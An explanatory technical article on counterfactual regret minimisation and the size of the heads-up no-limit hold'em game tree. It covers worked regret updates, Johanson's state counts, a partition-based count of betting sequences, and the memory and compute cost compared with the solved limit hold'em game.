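# Why counterfactual regret minimisation cannot be run over the full game tree of heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em

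## What are heads-up no-limit hold'em and counterfactual regret minimisation?

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em (HUNL) is a two-player form of poker. Each player holds two cards that the other cannot see, and may bet any whole number of chips up to everything they have. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) is an algorithm that computes strategies for games with hidden information. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced it in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), and *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) still describes it as the standard solver for such games.

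CFR improves a strategy by going through the game repeatedly, and in its plain form each pass covers every possible sequence of cards and betting actions. Johanson (2013) counted about 6 × 10^164 game states in HUNL in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, so no computer can finish even one pass. The programs that play HUNL at expert level use CFR on simplified copies of the game or on small parts of it.

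### The rules

Researchers mostly study the version of HUNL that the Annual Computer Poker Competition adopted in 2010. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) sets out its rules in full. Each player starts with 20,000 chips. Before any cards are dealt, the dealer puts 50 chips into the pot (the small blind) and the other player puts in 100 (the big blind). Each player then receives two private cards from a standard 52-card deck, and the first of four betting rounds, the pre-flop, begins. Three public cards go face up before the second round (the flop), one more before the third (the turn) and a last one before the fourth (the river). If neither player has folded by the end of the river, both show their cards. Whoever can make the better five-card hand from their own two cards and the five public cards wins the pot.

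On each turn, a player can fold, call or raise. Folding gives up the pot and ends the hand. Calling means matching the opponent's bet; when there is nothing to match, this is known as a check. Raising means matching the bet and adding more; the first raise in a round is known as a bet. A call normally ends the round, but the big blind may still raise after the dealer's opening call. The dealer acts first before the flop and second in every later round.

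In no-limit hold'em, a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to all they have left. The first bet in a round must be at least one big blind, and each later raise must add at least as much as the bet or raise before it. After a bet of 400, for example, a raise must be to at least 800. A player may always go all-in, which means betting every remaining chip, even when that falls short of the minimum. Once both players are all-in, the remaining cards are dealt and neither player has any more decisions to make.

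When the hand is over, both stacks go back to 20,000 and the players swap seats. This convention has the name Doyle's Game, after the professional player Doyle Brunson. In ordinary play the winner would carry chips into the next hand and the stacks would drift apart. Resetting them makes each hand a fresh play of the same game, so "solving" HUNL means solving a single hand. (Players use the word "hand" both for one such game and for a player's two private cards.)

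Results are measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/g. Poker players prefer big blinds per hundred hands, and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/g. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in the big blind and 500 in the small blind, an average of 750 mbb/g. Professionals consider 50 mbb/g a good margin.

### One hand through the game tree

Suppose Anna is the dealer and receives the ace and king of spades, while Ben receives two red queens. Anna raises to 300 chips and Ben calls, which makes a pot of 600. The flop is the king of hearts, the eight of clubs and the three of diamonds. Ben checks, Anna bets 400 and Ben folds. Anna wins 300 chips from Ben.

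This hand is one path through the *game tree*. The root of the tree is the moment before the deal. Each branching point is either a deal of cards or a player's choice of action, and every path ends in a leaf with a payoff for each player. The payoffs at each leaf add up to zero, so HUNL is a *zero-sum* game. A *game state* is the full sequence of cards dealt and actions taken so far, including both players' private cards. Dealing the private cards alone creates 1,624,350 branches, because one player can hold any of 1,326 hands and the other any of 1,225 hands from the remaining 50 cards.

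Neither player sees the full game state. When Anna raises to 300, Ben knows about the raise and his own queens, but Anna could have any of 1,225 hands. Those 1,225 game states look identical to Ben, so he has to act the same way in all of them. Together they form one *information set*, or decision point. Each legal action at an information set is one *infoset-action*. Here Ben can fold, call, or raise to any total from 500 to 20,000, so this information set alone has 19,503 infoset-actions.

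The *betting sequence* is the list of actions without the cards, such as "raise to 300, call, check". The *public state* is the betting sequence together with the cards on the table, which is everything both players can see. The public state after Ben's check on the flop contains 1,176 information sets for Anna, one for each pair of private cards she could hold given the three public cards.

A *strategy* gives a probability for each legal action at every information set a player might face, including those that never come up. Anna's strategy and the public state together determine her *range*, the probability distribution over the hands she may hold. Suppose, for simplicity, that she raises to 300 every time with a pair of aces, a quarter of the time with a seven and a two of different suits, and never with anything else. There are six ways to hold two aces and twelve ways to hold the seven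 and two, so the weights are 6 for aces and 12 × ¼ = 3 for the weak hand. Her range after the raise is therefore two thirds aces and one third bluffs. If Anna never bluffed, Ben could safely fold almost everything and her aces would win very little, which is why good poker strategies mix their actions at random.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In HUNL an equilibrium strategy cannot lose in expectation, over the two seats together, whatever the opponent does. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more it loses to its best possible opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. For a pair of strategies σ = (σ₁, σ₂), Li and Huang compute it as

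$$\mathrm{exp}(\sigma)=\tfrac12\sum_{i}\Big[\max_{\sigma_i'}u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\Big],$$

where $u_i$ is player *i*'s expected payoff and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other player's strategy. Each bracket is the most that one player could gain by switching. At an equilibrium both brackets are zero. The strategy of always folding has an exploitability of 750 mbb/g, since the opponent only needs to stay in and collect the blinds.

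### Regret matching

CFR gets near an equilibrium by self-play, updating its strategies with *regret matching*, a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, before CFR existed. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains the rule with rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar a round. Suppose a player plays rock against paper and loses a dollar. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won a dollar, so the regrets, measured as how much better each action would have done, are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Regret matching then plays each action in proportion to its positive regret, so it plays paper with probability ⅓ and scissors with probability ⅔. If the player next plays scissors and the opponent plays rock, that round adds regrets of 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the next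 strategy is (⅙, ½, ⅓).

A poker player makes several decisions in a row, and a strategy is a plan for all of them. Keeping a regret for every possible plan is impractical because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues instead kept a separate regret at each information set, and proved that a player's regret for the whole game is never larger than the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets, provided each is correctly weighted. Regret matching can therefore run independently at each information set and still reduce the total regret.

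### One iteration of CFR

Both players begin with a uniform strategy, in which every legal action is equally likely. Each iteration then has the same steps.

**Forward pass.** Starting from the root, the algorithm computes the probability of reaching each game state. If *h* is a game state and *a* an action there, then

$$\pi(h\cdot a)=\pi(h)\,\sigma(I,a),$$

where *I* is the information set that contains *h*. At a deal, the probability of the cards takes the place of σ. The algorithm keeps the contributions of chance and of each player apart. Suppose Anna currently raises to 300 with her ace and king half of the time, and Ben calls with his queens with probability 0.4. The state after the call then has a factor of 1/1,624,350 from the deal, 0.5 from Anna and 0.4 from Ben.

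When the algorithm weights Ben's regrets, it leaves out the probabilities of Ben's own actions. The remaining weight, 0.5/1,624,350, is the probability of reaching this decision if Ben does everything he can to reach it, which is why the method is called "counterfactual". If Ben's own probabilities counted, a decision he currently avoids would have weight zero and its regrets would never change. He might be avoiding it only because he plays badly once he gets there, and he could never find that out.

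**Backward pass.** From the leaves upward, the algorithm works out what each action is worth. The *counterfactual value* of action *a* at information set *I* for player *i* is

$$v_i(I,a)=\sum_{h\in I}\pi_{-i}(h)\sum_{z}\pi(h\cdot a,z)\,u_i(z).$$

The inner sum is the expected payoff from *h* onwards if player *i* chooses *a*, with each ending *z* weighted by the probability of reaching it under both players' current strategies. The outer sum adds these payoffs over all the game states that player *i* cannot tell apart, weighting each by $\pi_{-i}(h)$, the contribution of chance and the opponent to the probability of reaching *h*. For Ben's first decision, the outer sum covers Anna's 1,225 possible hands. The value of the information set is the average of its action values, weighted by player *i*'s current strategy, $v_i(I)=\sum_a\sigma_i(I,a)\,v_i(I,a)$.

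**Regret update.** Each action's regret grows by the difference between its value and the value of the mixture:

$$R^t(I,a)=R^{t-1}(I,a)+v_i^t(I,a)-v_i^t(I).$$

**New strategy.** Regret matching turns the totals into the next strategy. Negative totals count as zero, and each action's share of the sum of the rest becomes its probability:

$$\sigma^{t+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max\{0,\,R^t(I,a)\}}{\sum_{b}\max\{0,\,R^t(I,b)\}}.$$

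If no action has positive regret, the strategy at that information set gives every action equal probability. Zinkevich and colleagues also divide the regrets by the number of iterations, but that number cancels in this fraction, so the strategies are unchanged.

### A worked update

In this simplified example, Ben has the queens, faces Anna's raise to 300, and has only three actions: fold, call, and one size of raise. Values are in big blinds, so folding is worth exactly −1. We also assume that Anna makes this raise equally often in both iterations, so the reach weight is the same each time and we can leave it out of the arithmetic.

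| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, iteration 1 | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Value, iteration 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Regret from iteration 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Strategy, iteration 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value, iteration 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Regret from iteration 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Summed regret | −2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Strategy, iteration 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In iteration 1 the uniform mixture is worth (−1 + 0.5 + 2)/3 = 0.5. Raising beats that by 1.5 and is the only action with positive regret, so Ben always raises in iteration 2. Anna's strategy has also changed, so raising is now worth 0 and calling 1. Ben's strategy is therefore worth 0, and calling gains a regret of 1 while raising gains none. The total regrets are now 1 for calling and 1.5 for raising. Dividing each by their sum of 2.5 gives Ben's probabilities for iteration 3, which are 0.4 for calling and 0.6 for raising.

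If Anna had made the raise twice as often in iteration 2, that iteration's regrets would have counted double. The totals would have been −3.5, 2 and 1.5, and Ben would have called more often than he raised (4/7 against 3/7).

### Why CFR keeps the average

The output of CFR is the average of each player's strategies over all the iterations. At Ben's first decision this is the plain average, because he has made no earlier choice that could have kept him from it. Over the first two iterations it comes to ⅙ fold, ⅙ call and ⅔ raise. At later decisions each iteration counts in proportion to the player's own probability of getting there:

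$$\bar\sigma_i(I,a)=\frac{\sum_t\pi_i^{t}(I)\,\sigma^t(I,a)}{\sum_t\pi_i^{t}(I)}.$$

For example, Ben's strategies from iterations 1, 2 and 3 have weights ⅓, 0 and 0.4 on the flop after a call. The second weight is 0 because he never called in that iteration. With these weights, playing the average strategy is equivalent to picking one of the iterations at random and playing its strategy for the whole hand, as long as players never forget what they have seen and done.

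When both players' average regret is low, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Let *ū* be Anna's average payoff over all the iterations, and suppose that each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned Anna more than *ū* + ε against the strategies Ben actually used. A fixed strategy earns the same, on average, against those strategies as it does against Ben's average strategy, so nothing Anna can do against Ben's average strategy earns more than *ū* + ε. The game is zero-sum, so Ben's average payoff was −*ū*, and by the same argument he can earn at most −*ū* + ε against Anna's average strategy. Anna's average strategy therefore earns her at least *ū* − ε whatever Ben does. If both play their average strategies, Anna can gain at most 2ε by switching, and the same holds for Ben. This is a theorem in Zinkevich and colleagues' paper. Regret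 matching drives the average regret towards zero, so running more iterations can make ε as small as we like.

The argument works only if one player's gain is the other's loss, because otherwise the two bounds cannot be combined. Neller and Lanctot note that in general games, regret matching leads only to a *correlated equilibrium*, a weaker condition under which the players may coordinate through a shared signal.

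The proof does not cover the strategy of the latest iteration, and Neller and Lanctot call this the most commonly misunderstood point about CFR. Current strategies can change sharply, as Ben's did when he went from an even mixture to always raising. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai (2023) ran several popular refinements of regret matching, and their latest strategies did not converge even in a game with three actions per player.

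With some variants of CFR, the current strategy can also converge. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) used one such variant on limit hold'em, the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. They saw the exploitability of the current strategies fall towards zero, and discarded the average strategy after measuring it as more exploitable. They observed this in their runs but did not prove it. *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that the latest strategy converges for a newer variant, in zero-sum games where each player moves once. For plain CFR, the guarantee applies only to the average strategy.

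### What an iteration touches and what it stores

Plain CFR computes a reach probability for every game state in the forward pass and a value for every game state in the backward pass, however unlikely the line of play. For example, Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards and one round of betting, has 12 information sets of two game states each, so one iteration goes through 24 decisions and 30 endings.

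Good implementations process many states at once. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Li and Huang (2026) process all the hands a player may hold at a public state together. They also sort the hands to compare them at the showdown, which takes a number of steps proportional to the number of hands rather than its square. The results are the same as if each state were processed separately. On the river, each player's hand leaves 990 possibilities for the other's, so a method like this reduces the computation by a factor of about a thousand at best, and it does not reduce the number of betting sequences.

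The memory CFR needs is proportional to the number of infoset-actions. A standard implementation, as Johanson describes it, stores two numbers for each infoset-action, the summed regret and the running sum used to compute the average strategy. It doesn't need to store the current strategy, which can be computed from the regrets. Kuhn poker therefore requires 48 numbers. Ben's three-action decision requires six, which after two iterations are regrets of −2.5, 1 and 1.5 and strategy sums of ⅓, ⅓ and 4/3. Under the real rules, the same decision has 19,503 actions and requires 39,006 numbers. If Anna had raised to 301 instead, CFR would need another table of nearly the same size for Ben's decision.

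## How large is the game, and where does the size come from?

Johanson's total of about 6 × 10^164 game states is an exact count. His program produced it in nearly two days without going through the game tree. In poker, the cards never affect which bets are legal, so he could count the deals and the betting sequences separately and then multiply. If $B_r$ is the number of betting sequences that leave a player with a decision in round *r*, and $D_r$ is the number of ways to deal the cards up to that round, then

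$$\text{game states}=B_1D_1+B_2D_2+B_3D_3+B_4D_4.$$

### The cards

There are 1,624,350 ways to deal the two private hands. For each of these, the flop can be any three of the remaining 48 cards, which gives 17,296 possibilities. That leaves 45 possible cards for the turn and 44 for the river. Multiplying these numbers gives 55,627,620,048,000 possible deals by the last round, or about 5.6 × 10^13.

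A player can distinguish fewer deals than that, because the opponent's hand is hidden. Anna could see any of 1,326 private hands, 19,600 flops, 47 turn cards and 46 river cards, which makes 56,189,515,200 combinations. Multiplying this by the number of betting sequences gives the number of information sets rather than game states. The river has 990 times as many game states as information sets, because the opponent could hold any of 990 hands.

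Many of these combinations differ only in the names of the suits. Before the flop, for example, the ace and king of spades are worth exactly as much as the ace and king of hearts. Merging such cases reduces the 1,326 starting hands to 169 and the 56 billion river combinations to 2,428,287,420. The reduction cannot exceed a factor of 24, the number of ways to relabel four suits, and on the river it is about 23. An equilibrium of the merged game is also an equilibrium of the original.

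### Counting the bets

In limit hold'em, the betting is simple enough to count by hand. Bet sizes are fixed and the stacks are always large enough, so the betting in one round has no effect on the options in the next. The pre-flop round has 8 decision points (ignoring the cards) and 7 ways to continue to the flop. Each later round has 10 decision points, and the flop and turn each have 9 ways to continue. The number of betting sequences is therefore

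$$8+7\cdot10+7\cdot9\cdot10+7\cdot9\cdot9\cdot10=6{,}378.$$

This doesn't work for no-limit, where a player who puts in 15,000 chips before the flop has only 5,000 left to bet afterwards. Johanson instead used dynamic programming, building a table of partial results and reusing them. He noticed that within a round, a player's options depend on only three things: the chips they have left, the size of the bet they face, and whether they can check (or, for the small blind's first action, call) without ending the round.

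Suppose Anna raises to either 200 or 250, Ben raises to 400, and Anna raises to 600. In both cases Ben has 19,600 chips left, must add 200 to call, and can raise to 800 or more, so the same betting can follow. In total, 104 pre-flop betting sequences leave the player to act in this situation, and the program stores that count instead of the sequences.

The program computes such numbers by passing counts forward. The first decision, where the small blind has 19,950 chips left and must add 50 to call, has a count of 1 because there is only one way to reach it. For each legal action, the program adds this 1 to the entry for the resulting situation. One of the entries is for a player with 19,900 chips who faces a raise to 200. Anna can put Ben in that situation by raising at once, or Ben can put Anna in it by raising after she calls, so its count is 2. When the program comes to this entry, it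 adds 2 to the entry for each situation that can follow, and so on. When a call ends the round, its count carries over to the start of the next one.

The program has to finish counting the ways into a situation before it adds that count to the situations that follow. It can do this because chips only leave a player's stack, and the bet a player faces never shrinks during a round. If the program processes situations with the largest stacks first, and the smallest bets first among equal stacks, every action leads to one it has not yet processed, so a single pass is enough.

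With 20,000 possible stacks and 20,000 possible bets, the table needs about 400 million entries, and the program can reuse it in each round. The counts soon become too large for 64-bit integers, which have a maximum of about 1.8 × 10^19. The final count takes about 500 bits, so Johanson used a software library for whole numbers of any length. The program also computed the sizes of two earlier competition games, with stacks of 400 and 1,000 units, in under a minute each.

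The count leaves out moves that involve no choice, such as the checks that would follow once both players are all-in. These are the results for HUNL:

| Round | Deals | Betting sequences | Game states | Information sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | 1.62 × 10^6 | 2.05 × 10^95 | 3.34 × 10^101 | 2.72 × 10^98 |
| Flop | 2.81 × 10^10 | 1.02 × 10^121 | 2.86 × 10^131 | 2.64 × 10^128 |
| Turn | 1.26 × 10^12 | 1.12 × 10^138 | 1.42 × 10^150 | 1.37 × 10^147 |
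| River | 5.56 × 10^13 | 1.13 × 10^151 | 6.31 × 10^164 | 6.38 × 10^161 |

Nearly all of the game's states are on the river. The earlier rounds together contain about one state in 450 trillion, so the totals for the full game match the river figures to three significant digits. Merging equivalent suits reduces the number of information sets from 6.38 × 10^161 to 2.76 × 10^160.

The cards account for less than 14 of the 164 powers of ten in the size of the no-limit game. Limit hold'em has exactly the same deals but only 6,378 betting sequences, which gives it 3.16 × 10^17 game states. The difference in size between the two games therefore comes from the betting.

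### The figures in circulation

Researchers describe the size of HUNL with several different powers of ten, all of which go back to Johanson's count:

| Figure | What it counts | Johanson's value |
|---|---|---|
| 10^160 | Information sets after merging suits | 2.76 × 10^160 |
| 10^161 | Information sets | 6.38 × 10^161 |
| 10^164 | Game states in which a player has a decision | 6.31 × 10^164 |
| 10^165 | The same game states plus all the endings | 1.89 × 10^165 |

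Moravčík and colleagues write that the number of decision points exceeds 10^160, which is true with or without merging. *DecisionHoldem* (2022), which presents a later poker program, gives the same figure for the "decision-making space" without explaining what that measures. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, count 10^161 decision points. Their earlier paper, *Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, separates the two measures, listing more than 10^165 nodes in the game tree and 10^161 information sets.

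*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) also gives 10^165 nodes for HUNL, compared with about 10^17 for limit hold'em. The limit figure matches the count of game states excluding terminal states, so the 10^165 may be 6.31 × 10^164 rounded up.

Limit hold'em has the same ambiguity. Brown and Sandholm report 10^13 decision points, while Moravčík and colleagues put the number at just under 10^14. The exact numbers, which Bowling and colleagues also report, are 3.19 × 10^14 information sets before merging suits and 1.38 × 10^13 afterwards.

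Some published figures mix up different games. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Hopner and Loza Mencía, 2018) combines 6.3 × 10^164 states with 1.39 × 10^48 information sets. The second number is for an older competition game with $400 stacks. The two cannot describe the same game, because no information set in hold'em contains more than 1,225 game states. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives a range from 10^18 to 10^161 for no-limit hold'em. Its lower end is far too small for HUNL and close to the size of limit hold'em.

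### The comparison with Go

Moravčík and colleagues describe HUNL as comparable in size to Go, which they say has about 10^170 decision points. That figure is actually the number of legal arrangements of stones on a full-sized board, which Tromp and Farnebäck computed in *Combinatorics of Go* (2016), also by dynamic programming. The exact number has 171 digits and is about 2.08 × 10^170. A Go forum post, *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (2016), gives it in full.

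Players can reach the same arrangement of stones through many different orders of moves. On a two-by-two board there are only 57 legal positions, but 386,356,909,593 possible games. A game state in poker is a complete history, so Anna's raises to 200 and 600 belong to a different state from her raises to 250 and 600. Counted in this way, Go is far larger than HUNL. Tromp and Farnebäck prove that an *n*-by-*n* board allows at least

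$$2^{2^{\,n^2/2-O(n)}}$$

different games, a number whose exponent is itself exponential in the area of the board.

CFR has to work with full histories rather than just the current betting situation, because the route to a situation affects which hands the opponent is likely to hold. Counting only betting situations would make the game much smaller. Johanson's program distinguishes at most about three billion of them over the four rounds.

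### An average of three options

At the first decision of a hand, the first player can fold, call, or raise to any whole number of chips from 200 to 20,000, which makes 19,803 options. Across the whole game, however, Johanson counts 3.40 × 10^151 legal actions at 1.13 × 10^151 points in the betting, an average of about three per point.

A small game that Johanson proposed for testing new methods illustrates where the size comes from. It has blinds of $1 and $2, stacks of $20, a 20-card deck and only two betting rounds. Ignoring the cards, there are 1,188 decision points before the flop, with 3,561 legal actions among them.

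Some of these actions leave the round open, so the other player has to respond. Each of the 1,188 decision points except the first comes directly after exactly one such action, so there are 1,187 of these actions. Every decision point also offers one fold and one call that ends the round, with two exceptions. The small blind's opening call leaves the round open, and the big blind has no bet to fold to after that call. This gives 1,187 folds and 1,187 closing calls, for a total of 3 × 1,187 = 3,561 actions.

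The same argument applies to a round of any size. A decision with thousands of possible raises pushes the average up, but each raise leads to another decision point, which brings it down. After the flop there are a few more exceptions at the start of each round, but they are a negligible share of the decisions in HUNL.

Half of all the decision points in a round offer only two options. Whenever the opponent has not yet gone all-in, the player to act has exactly one way to do so, and the opponent can then only fold or call. Therefore, exactly as many decisions face an all-in bet as do not. Since the overall average is three options, the decisions that do not face an all-in bet must average about four, even though the first one has 19,803.

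### Raises as partitions

The number of betting sequences is enormous because of the minimum-raise rule, under which each raise in a round must be at least as large as the one before it unless a player goes all-in. With a big blind of 100, for example, the sequence "raise to 200, 400, 600" is legal because the raises add 100, 200 and 200.

A *partition* of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum, without regard to order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The number of partitions of *n* is written *p*(*n*), so *p*(4) = 5. In poker, the rule fixes the order of the increments, with the smallest first, so each partition into large enough parts corresponds to exactly one sequence of raises, leaving aside short all-ins.

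The game with $20 stacks is small enough to check this. After the $2 big blind, there is room for another $18 of raises, and each increment must be at least $2. Each raise sequence corresponds to a partition of a total from 0 to 18 that contains no 1s. Adding 1s to each of these partitions until it sums to 18 produces every partition of 18 exactly once, so there are *p*(18) = 385 sequences, including the empty one, where nobody has raised yet.

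Of these 385 sequences, 88 end with a player all-in and 297 leave both players with chips. After each of the 297, the next player can go all-in. In 88 cases this is a full raise and is already counted. In the other 209 it is smaller than the previous raise, and the rules allow it only because the player has no more chips. Adding these short all-ins brings the total to 385 + 209 = 594. The small blind can either start the raising or call first and leave the first raise to the big blind, which doubles the total to 1,188, Johanson's figure for the pre-flop decision points.

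There is a shorter way to write the result. The 297 sequences that leave chips behind are counted by *p*(17), and each of them gives one further sequence in which the next player goes all-in. Doubling for the all-ins and again for the opening call gives 4 × *p*(17) = 1,188. With blinds of $1 and $2 and a stack of *S* dollars, the number of pre-flop decision points, ignoring the cards, is

$$4\,p(S-3).$$

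This comes to 2.24 × 10^19 for $400 stacks and 8.55 × 10^31 for $1,000 stacks. Both figures agree with Johanson's tables for the two earlier competition games.

The partition function has a well-known approximation by Hardy and Ramanujan, which *Integer partitions with large Dyson rank* (2022) states as

$$p(n)\sim\frac{1}{4n\sqrt3}\,e^{\pi\sqrt{2n/3}}.$$

At *n* = 397, the value for $400 stacks, it is only about 2% too high. The number of sequences therefore grows exponentially with the square root of the stack. Quadrupling the stack doubles the exponent, which roughly squares the number of sequences.

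The minimum-raise rule makes the game smaller. If the raises in the $20 game could come in any order, with a minimum of $2 each, there would be 4,181 regular sequences of raises before the flop instead of 385.

### From one round to four

The minimum bet returns to one big blind at the start of each new round. The betting in a hand is therefore a series of up to four partitions, one per round, that must together fit within the same stack.

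The $20 game has two rounds, so its flop decisions correspond to pairs of partitions. Each part must be at least 2, and the total can be at most 17 so that both players still have chips. There are 2,648 such pairs. Each corresponds to eight betting sequences, because the first player to act may or may not pass up the chance to raise in each of the two rounds, and the last raise may or may not be followed by an all-in. This gives 21,184 sequences. But if nobody raises before the flop, the only way to reach it is a call and a check, so the factor of two for that round does not apply. This removes 4 × 297 = 1,188 sequences and leaves 19,996, which again matches Johanson's number exactly.

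For HUNL there are four partitions, no part can be smaller than 100 chips, and the total can be at most 19,899. The factor is now 2^5 = 32, and the correction for rounds without raises is negligible. In the notation of generating functions, the number of betting sequences that end with a decision on the river is very close to

$$32\,[x^{19899}]\;\frac{1}{1-x}\prod_{k\ge100}\frac{1}{(1-x^k)^4},$$

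where $[x^{19899}]$ means the coefficient of $x^{19899}$ when the expression is written out as a power series. The factor $1/(1-x)$ allows for totals below the maximum. Evaluating this with a standard approximation, the saddle-point method, gives about 1.13 × 10^151. Johanson's program found 1.13459 × 10^151.

By the same calculation, a typical betting sequence in the tree contains about 114 raises, with an average increment of about 174 chips, or less than two big blinds. Hardly any real hand resembles this, because people usually raise a few times at most, and by much larger amounts. Plain CFR still has to go through every such sequence.

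The average of three options per decision is a poor guide to the size of the tree. Three options at each of 114 raises would produce only about 10^54 sequences. The early decisions, which have thousands of options, are a tiny fraction of all decisions, so they barely affect the average, but every sequence passes through them.

### Is the size an artefact of the chips?

A number like 10^160 arguably owes more to the small chip size than to poker itself. A chip in HUNL is worth only a hundredth of a big blind, and most of the tree consists of long series of slightly different small raises. Johanson doubts that a player with a $20,000 stack gains much from distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet.

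Past games from the computer poker competition provide a test of this. In 2009, its no-limit game had blinds of $1 and $2 and stacks of $400. The stacks were 200 big blinds, as in HUNL, but the smallest unit was half a big blind instead of a hundredth. For 2010, the competitors chose to multiply the blinds and stacks by 50. The cards and the depth of the stacks stayed the same, so any difference in size between the two games comes from the smaller betting unit relative to the blinds. The competition's first no-limit game, played in 2007 and 2008, also had $1 and $2 blinds, but its stacks were $1,000, or 500 big blinds.

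| Game | Stack in big blinds | Smallest unit | Betting sequences | Game states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em | no effect | fixed bets | 6,378 | 3.16 × 10^17 |
| No-limit, 2009 | 200 | 1/2 big blind | 2.47 × 10^37 | 1.38 × 10^51 |
| No-limit, 2007–2008 | 500 | 1/2 big blind | 1.29 × 10^62 | 7.16 × 10^75 |
| HUNL, from 2010 | 200 | 1/100 big blind | 1.13 × 10^151 | 6.31 × 10^164 |

The objection is right about the exponent, because the finer chips alone multiply the number of game states by about 5 × 10^113, and even finer ones would increase it further. No-limit hold'em has no natural size independent of the betting unit. The figure of 10^164 applies to one set of rules, though these have remained the research standard. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), a test for poker programs, uses the same blinds and stacks.

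The coarser 2009 version still has 1.38 × 10^51 game states, about 4 × 10^33 times as many as limit hold'em. Increasing the stacks from 200 to 500 big blinds raises the count by almost 25 orders of magnitude, and the pre-flop round of the 500-blind game alone has more betting sequences than limit hold'em has game states. Before Johanson's count, Gilpin and colleagues had estimated that the 500-blind game had 10^71 states, which was too low by a factor of about 70,000.

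The partition formula also gives the size of the game when players can bet only whole big blinds. With stacks of 200 big blinds, each increment is then at least 1 and the increments in a hand add up to at most 199, which leaves about 3 × 10^28 betting sequences and 10^42 game states. Even this restricted game has more than 10^24 times as many states as limit hold'em.

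## What would one full run of CFR cost?

A run of CFR needs memory for its tables, time for each iteration, and enough iterations to reach a good strategy. Memory and time per iteration grow in proportion to the size of the game. In HUNL, either one alone makes even a single iteration infeasible, so a full run remains infeasible even though researchers have greatly reduced the number of iterations needed.

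### Memory

CFR stores two numbers for each infoset-action, and each number normally takes up 8 bytes. HUNL has 8.27 × 10^160 infoset-actions after equivalent suits are merged, so the tables would take up 1.32 × 10^162 bytes. Johanson expresses this as 1.09 × 10^138 yottabytes, where a yottabyte is 2^80 bytes, or about a trillion terabytes.

| Game | Infoset-actions | Memory for CFR |
|---|---|---|
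| Johanson's test game, $20 stacks | 4.47 × 10^8 | 7 gigabytes |
| Limit hold'em | 3.59 × 10^13 | 523 terabytes |
| No-limit, whole big blinds only | 2 × 10^38 | 3 × 10^15 yottabytes |
| No-limit, 2009 ($400 stacks) | 1.80 × 10^47 | 2.38 × 10^24 yottabytes |
| No-limit, 2007–2008 ($1,000 stacks) | 9.38 × 10^71 | 1.24 × 10^49 yottabytes |
| HUNL | 8.27 × 10^160 | 1.09 × 10^138 yottabytes |

The row for whole big blinds follows from the estimate of 3 × 10^28 betting sequences, and the other rows are Johanson's. Even the whole-big-blind version is far too large to store.

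Storing the numbers more compactly doesn't help much, because even with a single bit per infoset-action, HUNL would take up 8.5 × 10^135 yottabytes. Any algorithm that writes out its solution as a full table has the same problem, since a complete strategy has a probability for every infoset-action. At one byte per probability, the solution would be a sixteenth of the size of CFR's tables.

### The precedent of limit hold'em

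A full run of CFR is barely possible for limit hold'em. In 2013, Johanson considered an exact solution intractable on conventional hardware but conceivable on future machines. Bowling and colleagues announced a solution in January 2015.

The tables would have taken 262 terabytes even with 4-byte numbers, so they first had to be compressed. Every value was multiplied by a scaling factor and truncated to an integer, and the integers were arranged in an order that compressed well. This reduced the regrets by a factor of about 13, to under 11 terabytes, and the strategy sums by a factor of about 28, to 6 terabytes.

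The computation ran on 200 computers, each with 24 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and a one-terabyte disk. Even the compressed tables were too large for the cluster's 6.4 terabytes of memory, so they had to stay on disk. Bowling and colleagues divided the game into 110,565 subgames, one for each combination of 63 ways to bet through the flop and 1,755 flops (after merging suits). One computer handled the betting before and on the flop, and the other 199 shared the subgames. In every iteration, these 199 computers loaded each of their subgames from disk, updated it, saved it and sent its values to the first computer. Using disks added only about 5% to the running time.

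The algorithm was CFR+, a faster variant of CFR developed by Oskari Tammelin, one of the four researchers. Each iteration went through the whole tree, whereas many earlier poker programs updated only a random sample of it. An iteration took 61 minutes on average. The team ran 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core. Some of that time went into computing the average strategy, which Bowling and colleagues later discarded.

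The final strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. The researchers call a game "essentially solved" if a lifetime of play is too short to tell the strategy from a perfect one. They imagined a person who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, which comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so at 95% confidence such a player could detect a loss of about

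$$\frac{1.64\times5}{\sqrt{200\cdot12\cdot365\cdot70}}\approx0.00105$$

big blinds per hand, or just over 1 mbb/g. The solution falls below this threshold. It also shows that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g under perfect play.

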